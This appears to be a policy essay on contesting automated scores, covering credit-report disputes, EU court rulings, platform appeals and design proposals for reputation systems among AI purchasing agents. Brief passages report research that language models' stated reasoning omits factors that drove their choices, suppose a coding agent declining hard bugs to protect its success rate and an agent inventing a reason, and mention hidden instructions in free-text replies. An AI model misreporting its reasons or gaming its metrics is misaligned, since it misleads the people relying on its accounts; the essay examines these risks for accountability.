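An Austrian phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated credit check by what is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019.

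The scoring company had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that this was enough. But the score CK received from the scoring company showed very good credit, the opposite of what it had apparently told the phone company.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Sending them a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation doesn't satisfy this, because most people wouldn't understand it. It may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. The packaging firm could be told, "Without the latest bad rating, your score would have been 90%, above our 85% threshold."

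A company that says its answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out blanket refusals like those under an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This review procedure could suit disputed ratings well, because an authority could check a complaint without telling the seller which customer had made it.

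CK gained a right to see her real credit profile and to learn why it differed from the one she had received. But the case went back to Vienna for enforcement more than five years after the Austrian judgment in her favour.

She may also be unable to check the explanation herself. An expert for the Vienna court wanted her to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check it. The CJEU did not require the company to give her all of this. If she doubts the explanation, a court or authority will probably have to check it.

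### What Uber and Ola drivers got

Courts have also ruled on the scores and automated decisions that platforms use to manage workers. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company.

In one of them, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Three received messages without details, and Uber told all four that its decision was final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports Uber's defence that software had flagged the accounts but two members of its risk team had made the final decision. The court saw no evidence of how these employees had influenced the outcome for the first three drivers, so it treated those decisions as fully automated. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account.

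The other cases were about everyday scoring. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and worked out their average ratings. They asked Ola about a "fraud probability score", among other things. In 2021 a lower court found that the drivers hadn't shown that Uber's matching affected them significantly, according to EU Law Analysis (2021). The appeal court later largely sided with the drivers.

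According to Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the companies had to tell drivers the factors behind each decision and their relative weights "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. A lower court had already ordered Ola to let drivers see their passengers' ratings in anonymised form, according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*.

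Getting Uber to comply was harder. In October 2023, six months after the drivers won their appeal, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had given two of them more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and had explained nothing about the automated part. The judge thought that Uber might be withholding information on purpose. By then Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, and the sum was growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union, ADCU.

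Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If a purchasing agent shortlists three suppliers and an employee picks one, the suppliers it left out might have no right to an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling, eight months later, seems to narrow this gap when a separate company supplies the score, because the score itself can then count as the automated decision. An EU directive on platform work goes further by giving drivers and couriers a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system merely supported. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

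### Rights that firms don't have, and people might lose

The GDPR protects only people, so if the packaging firm is a limited company, it can't use any of these rulings to find out about its own score, though a freelance translator probably could. Firms have a weaker right under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, which requires online marketplaces to tell sellers the main factors that determine their ranking. The regulation covers marketplaces and search engines, so it probably doesn't apply to a buyer's own purchasing agent.

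Even that may be lost, because the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would largely repeal the regulation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It would also let companies refuse or charge for personal data requests that they judge abusive. The Commission's draft also reworded Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a marketplace to justify automated refusals, although people could still contest them.

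None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen notes that every line could still change in the negotiations. Article 22 has not changed since the CJEU interpreted it.

### Would disclosure help cheats?

Uber told the Amsterdam court that explaining its fraud checks would help people get around them. This is the main argument for keeping scoring rules secret, and some evidence supports it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which people could earn money if an app classified them in a particular way based on their phone use. People who knew the rule changed their behaviour to fit it. But the researchers also built rules that accounted for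 how hard each behaviour was to fake, and these worked better than standard rules even when everybody knew them.

The cost of faking an input therefore matters a great deal. Three more good ratings would put the packaging firm back above the threshold. On an open registry, it could post three fake ones for about a cent, and it could guess that good ratings help without knowing the formula. If the aggregator counted only paid orders that independent buyers had confirmed as delivered, the firm would have to deliver three orders. Telling it that late deliveries count double would then mostly encourage it to deliver on time.

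Rated parties can game some inputs that are hard to fake. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that doctors and hospitals responded partly by being more selective about which patients they treated, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. A coding agent that knows its success rate matters could similarly turn down hard bugs.

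The evidence that publishing scores improves conduct is also weaker than one might expect. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. This became a standard example of successful disclosure. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so later admissions looked low by comparison.

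Secrecy may not stop cheats anyway, because they can find a hidden threshold by trial and error. Suppose buyers contact only agents that score above a secret threshold between 0 and 100. A cheat could create an account with a fake score of 50, see whether any buyers contact it, then try 25 or 75, and keep halving the range. Seven accounts would be enough to find the threshold to the nearest point. The packaging firm can't do this because it has only one name.

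Secrecy is easier to justify for fraud detection. Tracing where raters got their first coins, for example, stops working once cheats know how to avoid it. An aggregator could reasonably keep such details secret and still disclose its formula, its treatment of old ratings and which ratings it counted. A party it accuses of fraud would need to know more. The Amsterdam court's compromise of disclosing the factors and their rough weights seems sensible for such cases, even if it gives cheats a few clues.

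### The reason an agent gives

A company that uses a formula can find out why it refused someone. If a language model made the decision, it will give a fluent explanation when asked, but research suggests that the explanation often leaves out a factor that affected the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so a reader who relied on the reasoning would usually have missed what had changed the answer.

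In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview, a task closer to choosing a supplier. When the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. Models could infer an applicant's likely race from indirect clues such as their college, and the resulting bias did not show in the models' written reasoning.

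These figures may not apply to today's purchasing agents, because newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and neither study involved reputation scores. But the shopping experiments found that agents were influenced by things they might well not mention, such as a product's position on the page. An agent asked why it passed over a product in the bottom corner might cite the price instead.

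Sometimes the model has no information about why a firm was passed over. Suppose the buyer's software requests a list of suppliers that score at least 85% from an aggregator, and the model receives only that list. The packaging firm isn't on it, so the model has no record of the firm. If the firm's owner later asks the agent why it didn't order from them, the model may make up a plausible reason, such as slow delivery, and the owner might then spend money on faster vans.

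### Records that would show the real reason

A log of what the agent saw and did would be more reliable than its own account. To be useful in a dispute, it would need to contain:

- the search that the agent ran, including any minimum score
- every candidate that came back, in the order the agent saw them, with their prices and other details
- each score at that moment, with the formula and the raters it counted
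- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its settings
- the final choice.

If a filter removed the packaging firm, the search shows that immediately. If the model saw the firm and chose a rival, someone can rerun the choice with one detail changed. Suppose the model picks the firm in 4 out of 100 reruns with its real score of 82%, and in 37 out of 100 with a score of 86%. The score clearly mattered, whatever reason the agent gave. If the model picks the firm more often only when it moves up the list, the problem was its position.

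Rerunning the model with different data shows how the change would have affected the result, which is the type of explanation the CJEU suggested for credit scores. Landau and colleagues would like decisions to be exactly reproducible, but many agents can't do this because a language model can choose differently each time. Counting how often each result occurs over 100 runs is a reasonable substitute, provided the model is still available. AI companies retire old versions, and a rerun on a newer model shows only what the newer model would do.

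Buyers won't want to give suppliers these logs, which contain competitors' prices and the buyer's own instructions. An independent examiner could run the tests and report only the results, much as the CJEU wants courts and authorities to handle trade secrets. But a buyer has little reason to keep evidence that might be used against it unless a law or a marketplace requires it to. The packaging firm would also have to know which buyer to ask, and it would have no way to identify a buyer that never contacted it.

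## How well existing appeals work

Suppose the packaging firm's owner learns which rating cost the firm its orders and can prove that the courier lost the parcel. The proof helps only if someone reviews it, decides before the firm runs out of money, and gets the correction to the buyers who stopped ordering. Millions of people already make similar appeals over credit reports and social media accounts. Many win, but appeals can take months, and winning sometimes makes no difference.

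### Disputing a credit report

Americans have had a legal right to challenge their credit reports since Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. Credit bureaus such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion collect records from lenders and debt collectors, which the law calls furnishers, and sell reports on most American adults. The Act sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. A lender or employer that turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell them. According to Senate testimony by the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, the notice must explain that the person can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate.
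2. The person disputes the entry with the bureau, which forwards the dispute to the furnisher. The bureau must carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", usually within 30 days.
3. The bureau corrects or deletes anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.
4. If the person asks, the bureau notifies anyone who received the report in the previous six months, or in the previous two years if it was for a job.

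In the first step, the person learns who turned them down and who supplied the data, so the refusal is no longer invisible. In the last step, the correction goes to those who acted on the error. But a lender that receives it does not have to reconsider its refusal, so the person usually has to apply again.

To find out how often credit reports are wrong, the FTC recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public in their demographics and credit scores. Each person went through their own reports (2,968 in all) with a helper and disputed any errors that could matter. One in four found such an error, and one in five got a credit bureau to correct something.

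Most of the corrections had little effect on credit scores. About 13% of participants saw their score change. Of all participants, 5% saw a change of more than 25 points, and 0.4% a change of more than 100. The FTC estimated that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance.

Four out of five people who filed a dispute got some change to their credit report, though not always everything they asked for. In a follow-up, the FTC surveyed 121 participants with at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was right. The other 84 still thought some of it was wrong, and half of them planned to give up. Nobody checked whether they were right, but some people probably do abandon valid disputes. These participants also had more help than most people get.

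The follow-up also found that deleted information came back for two people, about 1% of those whose reports the bureaus had changed.

### What happens when a dispute fails

Someone whose dispute fails can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that forwards complaints to companies and asks them to respond. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, nearly 38 times as many as in 2019. In 88% of the complaints that companies answered, the consumer said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company. Companies closed 40% of the complaints with some relief, such as a changed record, and 51% with only an explanation.

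The chance of relief depends heavily on the bureau and the year. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved between the summer and October of 2025. Equifax showed no similar decline. In January 2025 it had agreed, under a legally binding order, to pay $15 million and improve its handling of disputes.

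The declines came after the Trump administration stopped most of the CFPB's work in February 2025. Relief had also fallen earlier. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022) reports that in 2019 the three bureaus gave relief in nearly 25% of complaints that followed a dispute, but in 2021 they did so in less than 2%. The share rose again after the CFPB criticised the bureaus in 2022. The accuracy of credit reports is unlikely to have changed that fast, so the bureaus probably correct more errors when they fear a penalty.

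Record-keeping may explain some of the differences. In June 2026 the CFPB acknowledged that companies had been using different definitions of relief, and TransUnion told ProPublica that it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to another channel. Neither clearly explains why Experian's figure fell to almost nothing.

Complaints also take a long time. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to respond in the latest months it covers, up to mid-2025. Since the original dispute can take 30 days, a person could easily wait 80 days for a second refusal.

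Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whom ProPublica interviewed, waited much longer. Her credit score fell by about 85 points because her report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the bureaus, then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she mailed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she did not owe the money. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued the following month.

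Lawsuits can win compensation, but slowly. In 2022, a coding fault led Equifax to send out wrong credit scores for three weeks. *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports a $100 million settlement covering about 4 million people, or about $25 each before any legal fees. The settlement was still a proposal in October 2026, and Equifax denied wrongdoing, according to KIRO 7's *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). Receiving $25 four years later would do little for anyone who lost a house or a job because of a wrong score.

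### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people two ways to appeal when a platform removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. Under Article 20, the platform must reconsider its decision for free and cannot rely on software alone to do so. Under Article 21, the user can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays for the procedure and must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

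These rights could help a seller on an online marketplace who loses an account or reports a fake review that the marketplace refuses to remove. They probably wouldn't help the packaging firm, because a buyer's purchasing agent is not a platform that hosts the firm's account.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal appeals, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. That is nearly 50 million reversals, far more than any court or outside body could handle.

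Very few disputes go beyond the platform to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received about 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. One reason for the low number is that many users don't know they can appeal. The Centre complained in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that platforms were keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret".

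The Centre took an average of 65 days to decide. When it could examine the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, but the rate varied by type of dispute.

| The user's complaint | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended my account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform removed my content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
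| The platform left up harmful content | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

Account suspensions are the closest equivalent to exclusion by a reputation score, and the procedure works worst for them. Platforms usually failed to send the Centre the content behind the suspension. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the Centre can decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions. Default decisions made up about half of the total in the Centre's first report, according to RTÉ figures.

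A default decision is of little use if the platform ignores it, and the Centre rarely learns what platforms do with its decisions. It issued more than 1,000 on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. The Centre's criticism probably doesn't come from hostility to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* points out that the Centre started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's own Oversight Board.

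User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks compliance more systematically. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. People who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69% of the time, and those who complained about Meta's platforms less than 7% of the time. Two of the authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that the system is useful, but the Meta figures make it look less useful.

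TikTok's record shows that platforms can comply with outside decisions at scale when they choose to. Giving a platform an early chance to reverse its decision also helps. At the start of a case, User Rights shows the platform the user's argument and invites it to reconsider, and this step settled 35.8% of completed cases without a ruling.

### Drivers and couriers

Gig workers have more to lose from a suspended account than most social media users. A driver who waits 65 days for a decision loses over nine weeks of income from that app.

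The EU's Platform Work Directive sets much tighter deadlines. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must reverse it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. That deadline has only just passed, so it is unclear which countries met it and too soon to measure results.

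In the United States, the rules depend on where a person works. Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect in January 2025 and covers delivery couriers, among others. Companies must usually give 14 days' notice before deactivating someone, share the records behind the decision, and have a process for challenging it. A Washington state law covers ride-hailing drivers instead, and it funds a centre that helps them appeal.

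Seattle's ordinance also bars companies from deactivating workers solely because of their average customer rating. This rule may protect more people than an appeal would, because workers don't have to notice an error, gather evidence or wait. But it stops companies from using ratings alone to remove someone whose work is poor.

Good data are hard to find on how many deactivated workers appeal under these American rules, how long they wait and how many get their accounts back. Without such data, nobody can say whether these procedures work better than the DSA's.

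### Reversal rates and error rates

A high reversal rate does not mean that most of the original decisions were wrong, because the people who appeal differ from those who don't. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly treated people who appeal. If the reviewer is always right, then

reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

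Suppose buyers exclude 1,000 suppliers, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly excluded suppliers appeal but only 5% of the others do, there are 95 appeals and the reviewer upholds 50 of them, or 53%. Now suppose that most of the wrongly excluded suppliers never find out they were excluded, so only 5% of them appeal, while 30% of the others do. The reviewer then upholds five of 275 appeals, or 2%, even though 10% of exclusions are still wrong.

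A low reversal rate can hide a serious problem if the people who were wronged don't know about it. Suppliers that a purchasing agent filters out are in this position.

In the FTC's accuracy study, four-fifths of the people who disputed something got their credit report changed, but only a fifth of all participants had an error that a bureau corrected. The study could measure the second figure because it started with a sample of ordinary consumers and helped them check their reports, instead of waiting for complaints.

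Appeals Centre Europe's results depend on which cases you count. It ruled for the user in 88% of all its decisions, 59% of those where it saw the content, and 35% of those about account suspensions where it saw the content. The 35% figure may not hold for the suspensions it couldn't review. Platforms might find it easier to send evidence when they have a strong case, in which case the true share of wrongful suspensions would be higher than 35%.

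Selection can also work the other way. The Centre sided with the three campaign groups in 68% of the cases it could review, but the groups had gone looking for hate speech that platforms had missed, so this doesn't mean platforms get 68% of such decisions wrong.

Complaints are also spread unevenly across states. People in Georgia sent the CFPB about 463,000 complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, and people in Vermont sent 963. Georgia's rate per person was about 29 times Vermont's. Errors are surely not 29 times as common in Georgia, though they may well be more common there, so much of the difference must come from how many people know about the procedure or have hired a company to use it for them.

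### Reviewers who defer

An appeal also achieves little if the reviewer just accepts the original record. In its lawsuit against Experian, the CFPB alleges that the company routinely just forwarded disputes to the company that had supplied the information and adopted its answer, even when Experian had evidence that the supplier was unreliable. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* also alleges that deleted debts reappeared when a new supplier, such as another debt collector, reported them. Experian denies the allegations, and the case is still open.

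The FTC found that deleted items rarely return, but if the second allegation is true, debts that are sold or transferred may return more often. A bad rating could also return if one aggregator deletes it and then copies it again from another.

Reviewers may defer because they have no time to do anything else. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. If they had handled every item by hand, each working 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds per item. Software presumably dealt with many of the disputes, and TransUnion says it has since hired more people, but it won't say how many.

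Clearer evidence shows that people defer to AI even when they have time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists got 46% right and the least experienced got 20%.

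Those radiologists were making a first judgement, and no patient was arguing that the machine was wrong. An appeal at least gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the machine. But a reviewer of supplier ratings would probably have much less training than a radiologist, and might see only the score and a short complaint.

Requiring a human reviewer is therefore not enough, as the Amsterdam court recognised when it dismissed Uber's human review as symbolic. The Platform Work Directive tries to deal with this by requiring platforms to employ people with the training and authority to override automated decisions, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so. Researchers should make it an early priority to check whether these reviewers will use that authority.

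### The case against appeals

Proper investigations are expensive. If TransUnion had spent ten minutes on each of those 38 million items, it would have needed over 3,000 full-time staff. The problem is worse for AI agents, which often do very small jobs. Among agents on the Base blockchain with traceable payments, the median had earned $0.70 in total by May 2026, enough to pay for about a minute of a skilled reviewer's time. Having a person review a disputed rating would often cost more than the job was worth.

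Appeals can also be decided too late to prevent harm. If a false rating loses the packaging firm five enquiries a month, the firm will lose about 11 during a 65-day appeal, even if it wins. It will also miss the good ratings that orders from those enquiries would have brought.

Some people appeal against accurate records. Credit repair companies charge customers to challenge negative information, and Experian says some mislead people into thinking they can remove true entries. These companies can exploit the law, which requires a bureau to delete whatever it can't verify. If a lender doesn't reply, a true record of an unpaid debt can disappear. The DSA's default decisions have a similar weakness, since thousands of users won without anyone checking whether they had broken the rules. When an accurate negative record disappears, the next lender or buyer bears the risk.

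It is hard to say how common such abuse is. Companies returned about 470,000 (8%) of the complaints the CFPB sent them in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. A single bureau, one of the three big credit bureaus, made more than 90% of these returns. People with a credit problem often complain about several bureaus at once, so it seems more likely that this bureau is quicker to suspect fraud than that it attracts nearly all the fraudsters. According to ProPublica, the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led the bureaus to dismiss legitimate complaints.

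In its annual report, the CFPB also blames AI, saying that bad actors use language models and AI agents to submit masses of duplicate or baseless complaints. It doesn't estimate how many complaints AI wrote. Total complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have started the surge. They then grew more than sixfold by 2025, and AI may well have contributed, since writing a complaint with it takes almost no effort.

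An AI-written complaint can also be valid. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes a problem with the bureaus' software, which rejects batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences. Two people disputing real errors who ask the same chatbot for help may get similar letters, and the software could reject both.

In 2026 the CFPB made it harder to complain about credit report errors. It now tells consumers to dispute errors with the credit bureau first, and makes them attest that they did so more than 45 days ago or that the dispute is over. People who create an account must also verify an email address and a mobile phone number. Senators Andy Kim and Elizabeth Warren objected in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that no law requires people to go to the bureau first, and that the CFPB's announcement included no evidence of abuse. They also asked how people without a mobile phone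 could complain.

The phone check may well deter mass submissions, because thousands of phone numbers are harder to get than thousands of letters. The 45-day rule looks much less useful. An AI agent can easily wait 45 days and tick a box, but a person about to lose a mortgage cannot wait that long. The rule also depends on knowing who has already disputed an error, and the records conflict. About 90% of consumers who complained about inaccurate reports between January 2024 and June 2025 said they had disputed the problem before. Experian's records showed at least as many earlier disputes, but Equifax confirmed only about 37% and TransUnion about 30%.

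## What an agent ecosystem would need for decisions to be contestable

The designers of an agent market can match the protection they offer to what a rated party stands to lose, and appeals are only one kind of protection. Appeals over credit reports and suspended accounts are slow, and reviewing one properly can cost more than a small agent job is worth.

American courts weigh government procedures in this way under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Court disagreed, calling due process "flexible" and listing three factors to weigh: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would help; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

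The Court gave no formula, but a rough calculation shows why parties with more at stake should get more process. Suppose a wrongful exclusion would cost the packaging firm $6,000, and a human review would cut the chance of a wrongful exclusion from 10% to 4%. The review is then worth up to $360. For an agent with 70 cents at stake, the same review is worth about four cents, which might pay for an automated check. The stake includes everything the party could lose because of the rating, so it may be far more than the price of the disputed job.

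Waiting for a hearing was also less risky for Eldridge than it is for a supplier. Someone who won at the later hearing got full retroactive relief, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. A supplier that wins an appeal doesn't recover the orders it lost in the meantime, so it has a stronger claim to protection while it waits.

*Mathews* binds only governments, but legal scholars have applied the same tradition to scoring more widely. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argues that regulators should test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people should have a real chance to challenge decisions based on scores that misjudged them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) also argues for an individual right to contest decisions alongside regulation of whole systems. Even if a test shows that a score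 is right 95% of the time, a seller in the other 5% still needs someone to look at its case.

Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest in two ways. A law can set precise rules, such as an answer within 14 days, or looser standards, such as an answer within a reasonable time. It can also focus on procedure or specify what a person is entitled to, such as the removal of any rating that has no purchase behind it. Precise rules suit small disputes between agents because software can check a deadline or a missing payment at almost no cost. Deciding whether a translation was good enough takes a person or a capable model, so that kind of review makes sense only when the stakes are larger.

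### Why an explanation isn't enough

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge to a decision can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, or may know it but be unable to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or their reviewer may follow no clear standards. Or they may win and find that nothing changes. Most laws on explanations deal only with the first.

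Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers who got at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who got none won one of 11. How Stewart selected the cases probably explains part of this gap. The regulatory actions in the sample had all ended in a consent decree, a formal finding or a settlement above $50,000, so the challengers had already won, and regulators can often demand evidence. Stewart acknowledges strong selection effects and does not argue that access caused the wins.

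Evidence also didn't help challengers who had no legal claim. In all six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to the evidence but lost because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A service that republishes other people's ratings might try to rely on the same law.

### Proof of a dealing

The cheapest protection, which applies before any dispute starts, is to count a rating only if it comes with proof that the rater dealt with the agent, such as a payment or a signed task. A stranger could then no longer lower a rival's score for a fraction of a cent. The registry could check the proof when it accepts the rating, or an aggregator could check it later.

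People can still manufacture proof of purchase. A seller can pay its own agent through fake customers and get the money back, and a rival can buy one cheap job to earn the right to complain. Giving more weight to ratings of larger purchases would make this more expensive. Proof of payment also doesn't show that a complaint is fair, since the packaging firm's unhappy customer did pay for the lost boxes.

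### Notice that software can read

The aggregator is best placed to warn a rated party because it can detect when the score changes. Its notice could have fixed fields for the new rating, the rater's reason, the old and new scores, the formula version and the deadline for a dispute. The packaging firm's agent could then find the order within seconds and ask the owner for the courier's letter.

Stewart would also let people submit changed inputs and see whether the result changes, without seeing inside the system. The firm could then test for itself what effect the latest rating had, instead of relying on the aggregator's explanation.

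Notifying the firm of refusals is harder, but an aggregator could do it in some cases. A buyer that asks the aggregator for suppliers rated above 85% reveals its threshold. Each week, the aggregator could tell the firm how many searches had excluded it and how far its rating was below the threshold, without naming any buyers. The reports wouldn't cover buyers that download the ratings and filter them privately.

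Agents also need to list contact details so that notices can reach them. Xiong and colleagues found that 53% of agents registered on Ethereum and 37% on Base had never linked a file with their contact details. Most of these are probably placeholders that exclusion wouldn't harm, but any working agent among them would not receive the notice.

### Protection while a dispute is open

A right of reply lets the rated party put its evidence next to the rating. The registry can store replies cheaply, but they help only if buyers' software takes them into account. Free-text replies are also risky when an AI model reads them, because a dishonest seller could hide instructions to the model in one. Standard codes, such as "refunded" or "never a customer", with a link to the evidence, would be safer. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) warns that evidence at an ordinary web address can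 disappear or change, so the record should include a digital fingerprint of the file and a durable copy.

*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a way to leave ratings that nobody can link to the rater's address. This would protect honest customers from retaliation, but it would make it harder for sellers to reply unless an adjudicator could see the order without revealing the rater's identity to the seller.

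During a dispute, buyers could limit their dealings with the seller instead of cutting it off. The packaging firm's score without the disputed rating is 90%, so buyers could keep ordering from it, up to perhaps $500 until the dispute is decided. The limit has to apply to all orders combined, because a dishonest seller could otherwise take a hundred small orders. US credit card law, one of the systems that Kaminski and Urban study, similarly lets a cardholder withhold a disputed amount while the card company investigates.

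A marketplace that handles the payments could enforce such a limit, but buyers acting separately would have to share information about their orders to do so. If disputing a bad rating suspends it, sellers would have a reason to dispute every one to keep trading. To discourage this, the marketplace could require some evidence at the start of a dispute and allow each seller only one suspended rating at a time.

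### An independent decision

The adjudicator should be independent of the rater, the rated party and the aggregator. An aggregator has a reason to defend its scores, since each error it admits makes them look less reliable. A small fee on every transaction could fund the adjudicator, so that neither side of a dispute pays it directly.

Some developers are building such services. In the forum thread where De Rossi and colleagues presented ERC-8004, one developer describes a system called AgentBond, in which three reviewers see the client's request, the agent's script and its output side by side. When two agree, the system pays out the client's money or refunds it, and updates the agent's reputation. Under another proposal, three evaluators would give a verdict within 48 hours. The developers report working code but no record of real disputes.

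Three reviewers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Three copies of the same AI model that always agree are still right only 80% of the time.

AgentChain, another project in the thread, can settle disputes about computations much more reliably. If two parties disagree about the result of a program with four billion steps, they split the program into eight parts, find the first part where their results differ, and split that part again. After 11 rounds they have found a single step, which the contract can run to see who is right. This works only if everyone who runs the program correctly gets the same result, so it can't show whether a translation reads well or a parcel arrived.

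An adjudicator also has to consider relevant facts that the formula omits. Landau and colleagues argue that people who challenge a government decision must be able to present relevant factors that the automated process left out. Likewise, an adjudicator should consider the courier's letter even if the reputation score has no field for couriers.

### Expiry and correction

Old ratings should expire because sellers change and agents get new software. Under American law, credit reports drop most negative entries after seven years, but an agent that gets a new model every few months needs a much shorter period. Ratings on a blockchain can't be deleted, so aggregators would have to stop counting them after, say, six months. Cheats could wait this out, so proven fraud should stay on the record longer. Expiry doesn't help if buyers treat an empty record as a bad one.

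Corrections have to reach every copy of a score. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): ERC-8004 Feedback Summary (Informative)* describes a copy that records an agent's average ERC-8004 rating, the number of ratings and the time of the last refresh. If a rater withdraws a false rating, the copy stays wrong until the next refresh. Each copy could carry an expiry time, after which buyers ignore it. Entries in a purchasing agent's memory need expiry times too, and only the agent's operator can set them.

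Correction will matter more if developers combine the separate registries. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes one score for an agent across every blockchain it uses, which could be more than 23. False ratings, like good ones, would then affect the agent on all of them.

### Publishing the errors

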